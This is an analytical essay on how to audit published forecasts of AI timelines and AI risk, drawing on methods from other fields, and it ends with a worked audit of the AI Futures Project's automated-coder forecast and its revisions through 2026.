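A dated log of every version, with the reason for each change, would help to test whether social pressure influences published estimates. Social pressure becomes a more likely explanation if modellers tend to change their inputs just after seeing a date out of line with their colleagues' views, and the changes usually bring it closer to those views. Good advice from colleagues could produce the same pattern. An experiment could separate the two by randomly assigning forecasters to give either a signed public estimate or an anonymous one. If the signed estimates were closer to the prevailing view, the difference would measure the effect of social pressure.

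Forecasters who can't publish their beliefs could still leave proof of them. One reply to Yudkowsky suggests publishing a *hash*, a short code computed from a text without revealing what it says. If the forecaster releases the text years later, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed. Forecasters would have to register all their hashes in one place under their own names, since otherwise someone could hash ten forecasts with different dates and reveal only the one that turned out right.

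## What a credible audit process needs

Published code and dated forecasts help only if somebody checks them. A dozen specialists who rated research questions for the 2020 agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* put validating partly unresolved forecasts among the highest priorities. Six years later, Sarma and colleagues found that single teams or individuals still build most of the influential models, and that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce their results or look for coding errors.

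Crox, titotal and Alexander each checked one forecast on their own initiative and found something important, but each chose the forecast, decided what to look for and judged the results alone. A reader can't compare titotal's verdict on *AI 2027* with Alexander's on Cotra's model, because they didn't apply the same standards. A credible audit needs a procedure that would produce roughly the same ratings no matter who carried it out.

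### Earlier reviews and what they left out

In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) collected 67 published claims about the probability of 13 kinds of hazard, such as pandemics, nuclear war and asteroid impacts. Every source on AI relied at least partly on opinion. They rated ten methods for rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness, and every method scored low on at least one. Simple opinion surveys, the usual method for AI, scored medium for rigour and low for handling uncertainty. Structured discussions among experts scored higher on both but take more time and skill.

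These ratings apply to methods, but a reader usually wants to know whether a particular estimate is any good. In one of the raters' own examples, two assessments used the same simple model to estimate the risk that research on dangerous flu strains would start a pandemic. Both would have received the same rating, although their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, replied that easier methods tend to give worse results, so better estimates will generally take more work. He added that many decisions about risk don't need a probability at all. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) replied in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepting the trade-off but arguing that researchers could easily improve both ease of use and the quality of results. They had already pointed out one improvement that takes little effort: most people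 can learn to state their uncertainty reliably with a few hours of training, but few of those who had published estimates reported any such training.

The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues covers only AI, but it describes the field and rates types of evidence rather than individual forecasts. It rates the robustness of specific predicted dates as "low" and that of the general shift towards earlier dates as "high", partly because several independent methods agree on the shift. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. If so, the agreement between methods is weaker evidence than the "high" rating suggests.

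While checking the language models' drafts of the review, the human team caught references to nonexistent papers, misattributed quotations, and claims that were more confident than their sources. Each co-author then checked every reference separately. The published text still misdescribes the survey question on full automation of labor and gives the wrong date for the disclosure of OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath answers. People also make mistakes like these, in which the reference is genuine but the sentence citing it is wrong.

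### A correction borrowed from finance

*The Validation Crisis* (Saks, 2026), a self-published book by an engineer who builds trading systems, is the most ambitious attempt so far. Saks applies one statistical correction to several well-known forecasts and reports how much wider their ranges should be.

The correction addresses a common problem in finance. If a trader tests 200 worthless strategies on past prices, the luckiest will look, on average, about 2.7 standard errors above zero. The *deflated Sharpe ratio* allows for this by comparing the best strategy's record with what luck alone would produce in that many attempts. Saks argues that people who build timeline models also try many versions before publishing one, which makes their ranges too narrow.

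Saks admits that the finance assumptions don't fully fit AI forecasting. The formula requires independent results from an unchanging process, and AI progress meets neither condition. It also requires the number of versions the modeller tried, which forecasters rarely disclose. Until AGI arrives, a forecast of AGI in 2035 also has no measure of success comparable to a trading strategy's return.

A modeller who keeps adjusting inputs until the forecast date seems reasonable could make it too early or too late, and widening the forecast range won't correct its midpoint. The direction of the error is easier to predict in trading, because traders search for high returns and the search makes their results look too good.

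Before doing the calculation, Saks predicted that the method would widen the range of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast by a factor of at least 2.3, but the factor was 1.285. Saks reports the failure prominently, which is admirable, and blames overconfidence about the method rather than the method itself. But a factor of 2.3 wouldn't have validated the method either. If a range ran from 2026 to 2030, a factor of 1.285 would add about seven months at each end. To learn whether seven months is the right amount, someone would have to apply the correction to many old forecasts and count how often the widened ranges contained the actual outcome.

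Auditors shouldn't rely on the correction until someone has done that. They can already use a simpler idea from the same book and compare a forecast, exactly as it stood on publication day, with the data that have come in since. Alexander made this kind of check when he compared Cotra's growth rates with later measurements.

### How other fields check judgments

Roger Cooke's "classical model" gives experts more weight if they do well on calibration questions, whose answers the organisers know or can soon find out. The experts usually give ranges, and their weights depend on how often the ranges contain the truth and how narrow they are. Suppose an expert gives 20 ranges, each meant to have a 90% chance of containing the right answer. Missing four could easily be bad luck, since a well-calibrated expert would miss at least four about 13% of the time. A well-calibrated expert would miss ten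 or more only about seven times in a million, so an expert who missed that many would get practically no weight.

Beard and colleagues report that this weighting has beaten simple averages in several studies. The decision analyst Robert Clemen objected that researchers had tested the weights on the same questions they used to set them. He found no consistent advantage on questions that were held back. Beard and colleagues also doubt that the method suits existential risk, because nobody knows how well success on short-range questions predicts success on long-range ones.

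A skill test might work better on auditors than on forecasters. If an organiser plants a dozen errors in a copy of a model and a rater finds ten, the rater has shown the skill that the audit needs.

The European Food Safety Authority often has to assess risks for which it lacks data, and in 2014 it issued guidance on consulting experts. The guidance puts the people who need the answer, those who choose the experts and those who run the sessions in separate groups, which makes it harder for anyone to steer the result. It describes three ways to combine the experts' views: Cooke's method, discussion until the experts agree on what an impartial observer would believe, and a form of the Delphi technique.

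In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than averages of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Researchers already use the technique for AI risk. Good Judgment's *Meet Superforecaster® Malcolm Murray* describes studies in which participants share their reasons in writing and then update their answers. In one session, a superforecaster challenged experts' thinking on AI's cyber and biological risks.

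American intelligence analysts have had written standards since 2007, partly because of the mistaken 2002 assessment of Iraq's weapons. Analysts must separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives, and explain any change from an earlier judgment. They must also keep the probability of an event separate from their confidence in the analysis, as the UN climate panel does.

In 2019 Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues tested whether people could apply these standards consistently. Fifteen raters scored 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual scores were unreliable even after training, but averages across raters were reliable, and the researchers recommended using at least three raters. They didn't test whether reports with better scores reached more accurate conclusions, and the same gap makes the score in the 2007 climate audit hard to interpret.

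Banks use models to estimate how much they could lose, and in 2011 American regulators issued detailed guidance on checking them. The guidance called for people who hadn't built a model to examine its reasoning, monitor it in use and compare its results with outcomes. A year later, JPMorgan's reviewers still approved a new risk model whose spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The mistake probably halved the model's measure of volatility and made a set of trades look safer than they were. Those trades lost about $6 billion. A reviewer who recalculated a few cells by hand would probably have noticed the error.

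Regulators replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026. In its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the Federal Reserve expects the new version to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new version is only advice, and one of the regulators said that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", according to RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). Forecasters have no regulator, so an audit of their work will depend on their cooperation or on what they have already published.

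### The audit, step by step

The table combines these ideas into one process. The working days are rough guesses for a first audit of one medium-sized model by five raters.

| Step | Failure it prevents | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the claim and the version | Auditors and forecasters argue about different numbers | 2 |
| Choose principles and state the evidence for each | Auditors pick standards that suit the verdict they want | 10 |
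| Obtain the materials | Auditors mistake unpublished work for work not done | 3 |
| Have several people rate independently | One person's opinion passes for a measurement | 20 |
| Let the forecaster reply | Auditors publish their own misunderstandings | 5 |
| Rerun the model | Errors survive because the written description looks fine | 15 |
| Publish ratings without a total | Trivial faults count as much as serious ones | 5 |
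| Set dates for outcome checks | Nobody finds out whether the audit was right | 10, over five years |

Auditors should start with an estimate that people use to make decisions, since many published numbers influence nobody. They should copy its exact wording and record the date and the version of any code. Carlsmith's 5% and his later "above 10%" would need separate audits, for example, because only the 5% comes with a probability for every premise. Some groups revise their forecasts every few months, so an audit of a fixed version may be out of date by the time it appears unless someone adds a short note on what has changed.

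The auditors should publish their list of principles before they rate anything, and invite both forecasters and critics to comment on it. A dozen principles that don't overlap would be more informative than Armstrong's 139. Each should be labelled as resting on experiments, a mathematical argument or common sense. For example, the rule that a probability in a chain must be conditional on the earlier steps is mathematical and needs no experiment. The list will take a lot of arguing over, but later audits can reuse most of it.

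Auditors then need the materials behind the forecast, including code, inputs, earlier versions, individual forecasts and funding details. They need a "can't tell" rating for anything the forecaster doesn't provide, and they should publish what they asked for and when. Some evidence will be confidential. Sarma and colleagues suggest that AI companies could share internal data on the automation of AI research through a trusted consortium. This would let auditors examine an executive's forecast, but readers would have to take the auditors' word for what they found.

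### Choosing the raters and measuring their agreement

At least two of the five raters should know AI forecasting well, and at least one should know the experimental research on forecasting. Without AI specialists, the team may misunderstand how modellers test their work, as Schmidt said the climate auditors did. A team of only AI specialists may share the assumptions of the forecaster they are auditing, and in such a small field some may be the forecaster's friends.

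Raters should score everything alone, then discuss their differences and score again in private. This follows the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), which Beard and colleagues recommend for estimating risks. The auditors should publish both sets of scores, because the second set alone wouldn't show whether the raters had agreed from the start or one member had persuaded the others.

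The usual percentage of agreement can be misleading. Suppose two raters each mark 80% of the principles as violated, and they agree on 80% of the ratings. If they had each marked 80% at random, they would still have agreed 68% of the time ($0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2$). A measure called Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

$$\kappa=\frac{0.80-0.68}{1-0.68}\approx 0.38$$

On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, so these raters haven't done very well. Comparing their average scores would be even less informative, because two raters can have the same average and disagree about every item.

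More raters make the average score more reliable. If the correlation between any two raters' scores is $r$, the average of $k$ raters has a reliability of

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

where 1 means that the scores contain no random error. With $r=0.4$, three raters reach 0.67, five reach 0.77 and ten reach 0.87. Going from five raters to ten therefore doubles the most expensive step for a modest gain. The formula also assumes that the raters make separate mistakes, so it flatters a team whose members all learned about AI from the same few people.

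Another check is to have raters repeat a few of their ratings months later without looking at their first answers. In a study of sea-level rise, Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall asked experts for the same estimates two years apart. Beard and colleagues object that a changed answer might mean an expert had learned something. This is less of a problem for an audit, because the raters judge the same version of a document both times.

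### Replies, reruns and very low estimates

The forecaster should see the draft and have a few weeks to correct facts. Lifland's check of titotal's draft shows that even critics and the people they criticize can cooperate in this way. The forecaster's reply should appear in full next to the audit. A log should show which ratings the auditors changed and why, because a determined forecaster may keep objecting until tired raters give in.

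Replies also help with the rerun, because the person who wrote the code usually knows how to make it work. The auditors should first reproduce the published answer on another computer, then vary the uncertain inputs. Saks counts about 70 inputs in Davidson's model, which makes 2,415 pairs and 54,740 groups of three, too many to examine individually. But a computer can draw random values for all 70 at once, thousands of times, and show which inputs account for most of the variation in the forecast date. It can also reveal inputs that matter only in combination, like Cotra's growth rate and her cap on the savings from better algorithms. The auditors should get the range for each input from someone other than the modeller, since random draws can't correct a range that is too narrow.

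Many estimates have no model to rerun, but auditors can still redo the arithmetic, combine the individual forecasts by a different rule, or ask a new group of people the same question in different words.

An audit may find a serious flaw in the reasoning behind a probability, and readers will want to know what to believe instead. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) deals with this problem, and argues that an estimate of a rare disaster has to allow for errors in the theory, the model and the calculation. If there is a chance $f$ that the argument is worthless, and $b$ is the probability a reader would give without it, then a published estimate of $p$ becomes

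$$(1-f)\,p+f\,b$$

Suppose a reader thinks an argument has a 10% chance of being worthless, and would put extinction from AI at 5% without it. For that reader, an estimate of 0.38%, like that of the 2022 tournament's superforecasters, rises to 0.84%, while an estimate of 20% falls only to 18.5%. Because the same doubt more than doubles the low estimate and hardly affects the high one, people who publish very low probabilities need especially sound arguments. Auditors shouldn't publish a corrected probability, because it would depend on the reader's starting estimate, and another reader might start from 0.01%.

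### Ratings and later checks

A total score would treat a missing funding statement and a badly wrong growth rate as equal faults. Auditors can avoid this by rating each principle separately and reporting the spread among raters, the strength of the evidence for the principle and, where they could measure it, the effect on the forecast. Correcting one growth rate moved the forecast from the simplified version of Cotra's model by about ten years, so the audit should report that error before discussing the layout of a spreadsheet. Journalists will still want a single number, and some will add up the ratings themselves. An opening paragraph on the two or three most important faults would give them a better summary to quote.

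The auditors should also list predictions that follow from the forecast and will resolve within a few years, such as the growth of computing power or the length of the tasks AI can complete. Someone has to be responsible for checking these predictions, and the original budget has to cover that work, since few funders will pay in 2031 to finish a project from 2026.

Over time, these checks could show whether the ratings predict accuracy. If 60% of inaccurate forecasts and 30% of accurate ones failed a particular principle, researchers would need about 40 forecasts of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers can't run this test on forecasts of extinction, but tournaments and surveys have produced plenty of short-range AI forecasts with known outcomes. The raters would have to work without knowing the results, which isn't easy for well-known ones such as AI's gold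 medal at the mathematics olympiad.

### Who could pay for it

The eight steps add up to 70 working days. At $1,000 a day, the first audit would cost about $70,000, and later ones should be cheaper. That is small compared with the budgets of the organisations that produce the estimates, so the amount may be less of an obstacle than finding a suitable funder.

Forecasters could pay for audits of their own work, but auditors who depend on them for business would have a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. Coefficient Giving is an obvious philanthropic funder, but under its old name it commissioned the reports by Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson. AI companies also have a stake in the results, because they want to raise money and avoid some kinds of regulation. Sarma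 and colleagues suggest government research agencies, which have fewer ties to the forecasters, though a government may also prefer estimates that support its existing AI policy.

A funder who dislikes an estimate could order an audit of it and leave rival estimates alone. To prevent this, several funders with different interests could pay into a common fund run by a separate board. The board would choose which estimates to audit by a published rule, such as taking those that official documents cite most often, and would pay the raters before anyone knew the results.

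A university or an established research organisation could host the audits. The Forecasting Research Institute has much of the necessary expertise, but it shouldn't audit its own panel, and RAND would have a similar difficulty with its own review. Sarma and colleagues want validation work to be based in universities, civil society, government and international partnerships, so that it doesn't depend on a single institution. Two hosts could also occasionally audit the same forecast separately. If their ratings differed widely, readers would know the procedure wasn't yet reliable.

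No host could force forecasters to take part, but funders could make cooperation a condition of their grants. Newspapers and officials could also ask whether an estimate has been audited before they repeat it.

### What AI systems could do

AI could make most of these steps cheaper. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, written in July 2026, describes asking a forecasting system whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system gave a probability of 7%, citing 212 sources, and the forecast took five minutes and cost $8. Another system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Hiring a team of human superforecasters can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

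Agreement between the three forecasts doesn't show that they are right, and the evidence that AI forecasters match top humans comes mostly from questions about near-term events. When the same two systems put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI at 1% and 2.2%, the essay's author, who supports such a treaty, set the answers aside because the question seemed too different from any the systems had been tested on. That objection may be reasonable, but people also tend to raise it against forecasts they dislike. An audit that relied on an AI system to judge whether a 10% risk of extinction is correct would run into the same dispute.

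AI systems are much better suited to tasks whose results a person can check. They can install old code, reproduce a published date, test thousands of combinations of inputs, and trace each number to its source. In the RAND project, language models from late 2025 sometimes invented references, so a person should still open the source before accusing anyone of misquoting it.

AI systems could also rate forecasts against the principles, but several copies of one model shouldn't count as separate raters, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Systems from different companies may share errors too. If the forecast comes from the head of an AI company, that company's model is a poor choice of rater.

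Auditors could use planted errors to decide how much of the work to hand over to AI systems. They could put the same dozen mistakes into a copy of a forecasting model, give it to human raters and to AI systems, and count the mistakes and false alarms each reports. Each test would need new errors, because an AI system might have read about the old ones.

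## A worked audit of the AI Futures timeline model

The AI Futures Model suits a trial audit because it is current, newspapers report its dates, and its forecasters explain their work in unusual detail. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced it on 31 December. This section audits the date by which the forecasters then gave a 50% chance that an automated coder would exist. Their later revisions also matter because they show how well that date held up.

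One rater produced the ratings below, and the forecasters' replies are guesses at what they would say, based on their published work. The audit illustrates the process and shouldn't be treated as the verdict of an independent panel.

### How the model turns coding tasks into a date

The December version replaced the April 2025 model that titotal had criticised. (In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters acknowledge that some of the criticisms helped them design the new one.) It works roughly like this:

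1. The forecasters extend the trend in METR's time horizons and guess how long a task an AI must be able to handle before it could replace a company's programmers. They use a stricter horizon than METR's usual one, based on tasks that AI completes 80% of the time instead of half the time.
2. They convert that horizon into effective compute and forecast when the leading company will have enough. They expect growth in its computing power and staff to slow down.
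3. They add a feedback loop like Davidson's, in which AI that writes code speeds up AI research. The effect has limits, because researchers with plenty of code still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

A computer repeats the calculation many times with inputs drawn from one forecaster's ranges, which gives a spread of dates. The forecaster then adjusts the spread by judgment. These are the adjusted medians for the automated coder:

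| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2027 |

The last row is an inference. In November the forecasters said that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and by their definition such an AI can also do all the coding. Lifland's median therefore moved at least two years earlier in under three months. It stayed within the range he had published in August, which put 80% of his probability between June 2027 and October 2070.

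Kokotajlo and colleagues gave several reasons for the April revision. METR had published new measurements, and Kokotajlo now thought that time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also cut the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That cut was a judgment call, and at a steady four months per doubling, it alone brings the date forward by about six months.

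The ratings are as follows, with the alternative that a second rater could most easily defend:

| Standard | Rating | Defensible alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Defined event | Partly met | Not met |
| Base rates | Not met | Partly met |
| Decomposition and sensitivity | Partly met | Met |
| Combination | Partly met | Not met |
| Disclosure | Met | Partly met |
| Track record | Partly met | Met or not met |

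### Whether anyone could tell that an automated coder had arrived

The forecasters define the automated coder much more precisely than most people define AGI. The AI must do a leading company's coding with 5% of the company's computing power, as fast as the company's human programmers would without any AI. The definition specifies a task, a computing budget and a comparison, so the event is at least partly defined.

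But no company is likely to run the comparison, which would require some programmers to work without AI and some AI systems to work without programmers. The forecasters don't name anyone to judge the result, and the company would hold most of the evidence. Two well-informed people could easily disagree by a year about when the milestone was reached.

The forecast also assumes that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. The AI Futures Project explained this in its August update. Before that, the supplementary materials had implied that the dates allowed for such slowdowns, while some of the forecasters were assuming there would be none, so a reader in December couldn't have known whether the dates allowed for them. If no automated coder exists in 2030, the forecasters could blame any new regulation or any company that delayed a model, unless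 they say beforehand what would count as a slowdown.

They would probably reply that a forecast that leaves out slowdowns is more useful to governments deciding whether to impose one. That is a good reason to publish it, but a stricter rater could still say "not met", because the milestone has no resolution criteria.

### One base rate, set aside

The December post compares the model with expert surveys, estimates based on the brain, and a projection of AI companies' revenue. On the forecasters' figures, revenue of about $20 billion growing 4.1-fold a year would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. They add that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. This base rate counts against the projection, but they set it aside, arguing that AI could be an exception because it can in principle do everything.

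They may be right, but they don't estimate how often comparable trends have lasted as long as their forecast requires, or how long it took to automate comparable jobs. The closest they come is a rule of thumb in a footnote, that a trend will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. METR's trend starts in 2019, so at the end of 2025 the rule supported extending it to about 2032. Kokotajlo's median was well before that date, and Lifland's was right around it.

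The forecasters could say that no good reference class exists, and that extending a measured trend already relies on the past. Someone persuaded by this might choose "partly met". The forecasters could also point out that the model estimates how quickly AI will learn to choose good experiments from data on how fast AI has passed through the human range on other skills. But that estimate matters mostly after the automated coder arrives, so it has little bearing on the date under audit.

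### Time horizons and the inputs that decide the date

The AI Futures Model splits the question into parts that people can argue about separately, and anyone can change the inputs on its website. But its forecast depends heavily on one of them. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 inputs in the AI Futures Model, compared with 8 in METR's own, and calculates that a single input could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That input controls whether each doubling of the time horizon comes faster than the last.

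Kokotajlo had tried a milder version of the same test in December. With his other inputs unchanged, assuming a steady doubling time moved his date from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 at the faster pace of recent years. The data don't clearly support the accelerating curve. Epoch AI found strong evidence of a recent speed-up in METR's horizons and two other measures, but two straight lines fitted best, which suggests a switch from one steady rate to a faster one.

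Time horizons have other weaknesses as an input, several of which Kokotajlo lists himself:

- Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. He wonders whether a month would be enough or whether it would take a hundred years.
- The people METR timed on the longer tasks tended to be more skilled than those it timed on the shorter ones.
- Because of the way METR fits its curve, an AI that improves on some tasks can end up with a shorter measured horizon.
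- Longer tasks cost much more to build and time, so METR may have to stop measuring just as the trend becomes most informative.

The forecast date also depends on which tasks are used to measure the horizon. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI's horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's set. That is 4.3 doublings, which would make the date about 17 months earlier at Kokotajlo's pace. On typical internal tasks at AI companies, the horizon seems to be two or three times shorter than METR's, which would make the date later. A forecaster could compensate by changing the required horizon for each set of tasks, but the required horizon is already a guess.

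In August the forecasters moved most of the weight to uplift. If AI now speeds up programmers by a factor of $u$, an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of $U$, and the gain $u-1$ doubles every $d$ months, the wait is

$$d\,\log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}\ \text{months}$$

Kokotajlo's estimates are $u=2$, $d=5$ and $U=20$. Changing one at a time to another value that Lifland and colleagues mention gives:

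| Change | Months from August 2026 | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.04 (low end of a METR study) | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift today is 4 (Anthropic staff survey) | 13 | September 2027 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The new method is less sensitive to the shape of the curve, which addresses METR's main complaint, but the date now depends on how much AI is helping programmers today. Estimates of this vary widely. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in METR's study. Anthropic's staff may overestimate how much AI helps.

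A reader commenting on the August update also objected that high uplift doesn't prove a company could do without its programmers. An engineer who only has to check an AI's work might get 20 times as much done, but the AI could still be useless without the check. The full model deals with this by assuming that AI will eventually be able to do every coding task. Halstead allows that progress may slow because companies can't trust AI to work unsupervised.

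The rating is below "met" because neither the December nor the August post ranks the inputs by how much they change the forecast date. A second rater might still choose "met", since few timeline models let outsiders test so much.

### Agreement among three methods and three colleagues

The August update combines three methods of estimating what an automated coder requires, based on uplift, time horizons and revenue. Each forecaster chooses how to weight them. All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident.

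The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all three, and they share the same forecast of computing power and the same feedback from AI. If they understate that feedback, all three dates will be too late. In a footnote, the forecasters say they may have been subconsciously biased towards inputs that confirmed their views. They tried to set the inputs before looking at the results, but Lifland had already seen the simple uplift model's results when he set his uplift inputs.

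The forecasters aren't independent of each other either. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months partly because he deferred to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. No outsiders contribute to the combined forecast, although some have forecast related questions. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Given what has happened since, including outside forecasters might well have made the August dates less accurate, but readers would have seen how much their forecasts differed from the group's.

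*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists many sceptics, as well as several people outside the project who also revised their timelines in November. Those who revised were responding to the same METR report as the forecasters, so their agreement adds little evidence.

The forecasters publish their dates separately instead of combining them, which they could defend as the best way to show disagreement. But this leaves very little combining to rate, so a rating of "not met" would be reasonable.

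### What readers can check

Disclosure is the model's strongest point. Readers can look up dated versions of each forecast, see the inputs, and find correction notes in the posts. The December post also explains why the new model's date for coding automation was about five years later than the old one's. Weaker feedback from AI accounted for two years, slower growth in computing power and staff for one, a new limit on computing power for experiments for one, and revised inputs for one.

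The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives each forecaster's medians for AGI as far back as the records allow. Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018, 2027 by the end of 2022, and December 2030 in January 2026. The forecasters published the list partly because newspapers had exaggerated the change by comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues have since added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) saying that 2027 was their most likely year and their medians were somewhat later.

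Kokotajlo wrote in December that private information pushed him towards earlier dates, and one of his sources for today's uplift is a private estimate by Greenblatt. The posts also differ slightly on Lifland's earlier median, which was mid-2032 in December but which the April update gives as early 2032. The forecasters would probably reply that they can't publish what others told them in confidence and that they did at least mention it. A reader who thinks outsiders should be able to reconstruct every revision could choose "partly met".

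### How the forecasters graded themselves

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions that *AI 2027* had made for 2025, and these are the main results:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Speed-up of AI research from AI | Rising through 2025 | By late 2025, about what they had assumed for early 2025 |
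| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| 80% time horizon | Two different curves | 1.04 times the pace of one, 0.66 times the pace of the other |
| Computing power | Steady growth | Mostly on pace, though perhaps not for the largest training run |

The speed-up of AI research fell furthest behind the scenario. SWE-bench scores also lagged, rising 2.5 points from 72%, compared with 13 points in the scenario. The time horizon has two grades because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. Progress kept up with a central curve from the model behind the scenario, but not with the published curve.

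The forecasters chose the questions, the scores and the averaging method, but they didn't especially favour themselves. Their headline figure of 65% of the predicted pace comes from averaging within categories first, while a plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%. In a discussion with readers, the AI Futures Project also accepted that the grade for AI's effect on research was arguably too harsh, because the starting estimate had been too high.

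The August regrading put progress at 70–90% of the predicted pace, but this result is harder to interpret because the forecasters had by then removed some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The SWE-bench miss no longer counted, so part of the improvement may come from dropping those predictions. An outside grader would have reported the results with and without them.

None of this tests the December model directly. *AI 2027* describes faster AI progress than its writers' median forecasts implied, so they should have expected actual progress to be slower.

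The model's first real test came in November, when the forecasters concluded that AI was speeding up AI progress 1.7-fold and that the model had been wrong. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the evidence. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been gaining points on an index of test scores 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI. The extra speed is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI alone raised the speed from 1 to about 1.7.

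If AI's share were half instead of 80%, the figure would be 1.45. METR also tried other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, and the lowest result was a pace only 1.1 times the old one, which would leave almost no speed-up to attribute to AI. The public version omits the evidence that growth in training compute can't explain the speed-up. The model probably did fail, but much of the argument that it did rests on a guess and some unpublished evidence. If it failed, the most likely cause is the weaker feedback from AI, the change that had added the most time to the December forecast.

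The forecasters announced the failure themselves, within a week of METR's report. They meet the standard if it means keeping score in public, but not if it requires evidence that this model makes accurate forecasts, because the model is less than a year old and got its most important early test wrong.

### How much of the date is judgment

In December, the model gave a median of late 2030 with Lifland's inputs. He added about a year and a half because the model might contain unknown mistakes and a shortage of training data might slow progress. He also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the range. In August, two of the three also made modest changes. Kokotajlo moved the date one month earlier, and Halstead cut the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

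These adjustments are easy to see, but much of the judgment comes earlier, in choosing the model's inputs. The forecasters say that only some inputs come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. In December, the same equations gave 2029 with Kokotajlo's inputs and late 2030 with Lifland's. A forecaster who accepts the model's date unchanged therefore still relies heavily on judgment.

By November, the forecasters were relying largely on judgment. Lifland and colleagues kept the model but discarded every simulated future that didn't match their reading of METR's report. The model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance, so fewer than 400 of every 10,000 of Kokotajlo's simulations would have shown it. The remaining simulations gave a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher, and the date moved later when they also had to match an estimate for May 2026. The forecasters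 also used several simpler extrapolations, most of which pointed to the second half of 2027. They considered several explanations for the model's failure but reached no firm conclusion, so they were relying on rare runs of a model they knew was wrong without knowing why.

It isn't clear whether their adjustments improve the forecasts. Lifland pushed the old model's date later and by December 2025 was glad he had, but he did the same with the new model's date for similar reasons and in November had to move it back by years.

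### What would improve the estimate most

Better measurements of uplift would help more than another refinement of the model. Varying uplift from 1.04 to 4 moves Kokotajlo's date by more than two and a half years, and he has said he would prefer to extrapolate from a good uplift study every six months. AI companies could run such a study on their own staff by randomly choosing which tasks people do without AI. METR could check the data and publish the results, including how many people refused to work without AI.

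The milestone also needs a practical test. Once a year, an outside evaluator could randomly sample coding projects from a leading company and give some to AI alone and the rest to engineers without AI. An automated coder would have arrived when the AI finished as much acceptable work as the engineers in the same time, within the 5% limit on computing power. The forecasters would have to list in advance what counts as a deliberate slowdown and give a second forecast date that allows for one.

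Finally, they could score the model and their own judgment separately. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project invited people to forecast the year's benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion. For questions like these, each forecaster could record the model's unadjusted output and their own forecast before the year begins. After a few years, readers could compare the scores to decide which to use.
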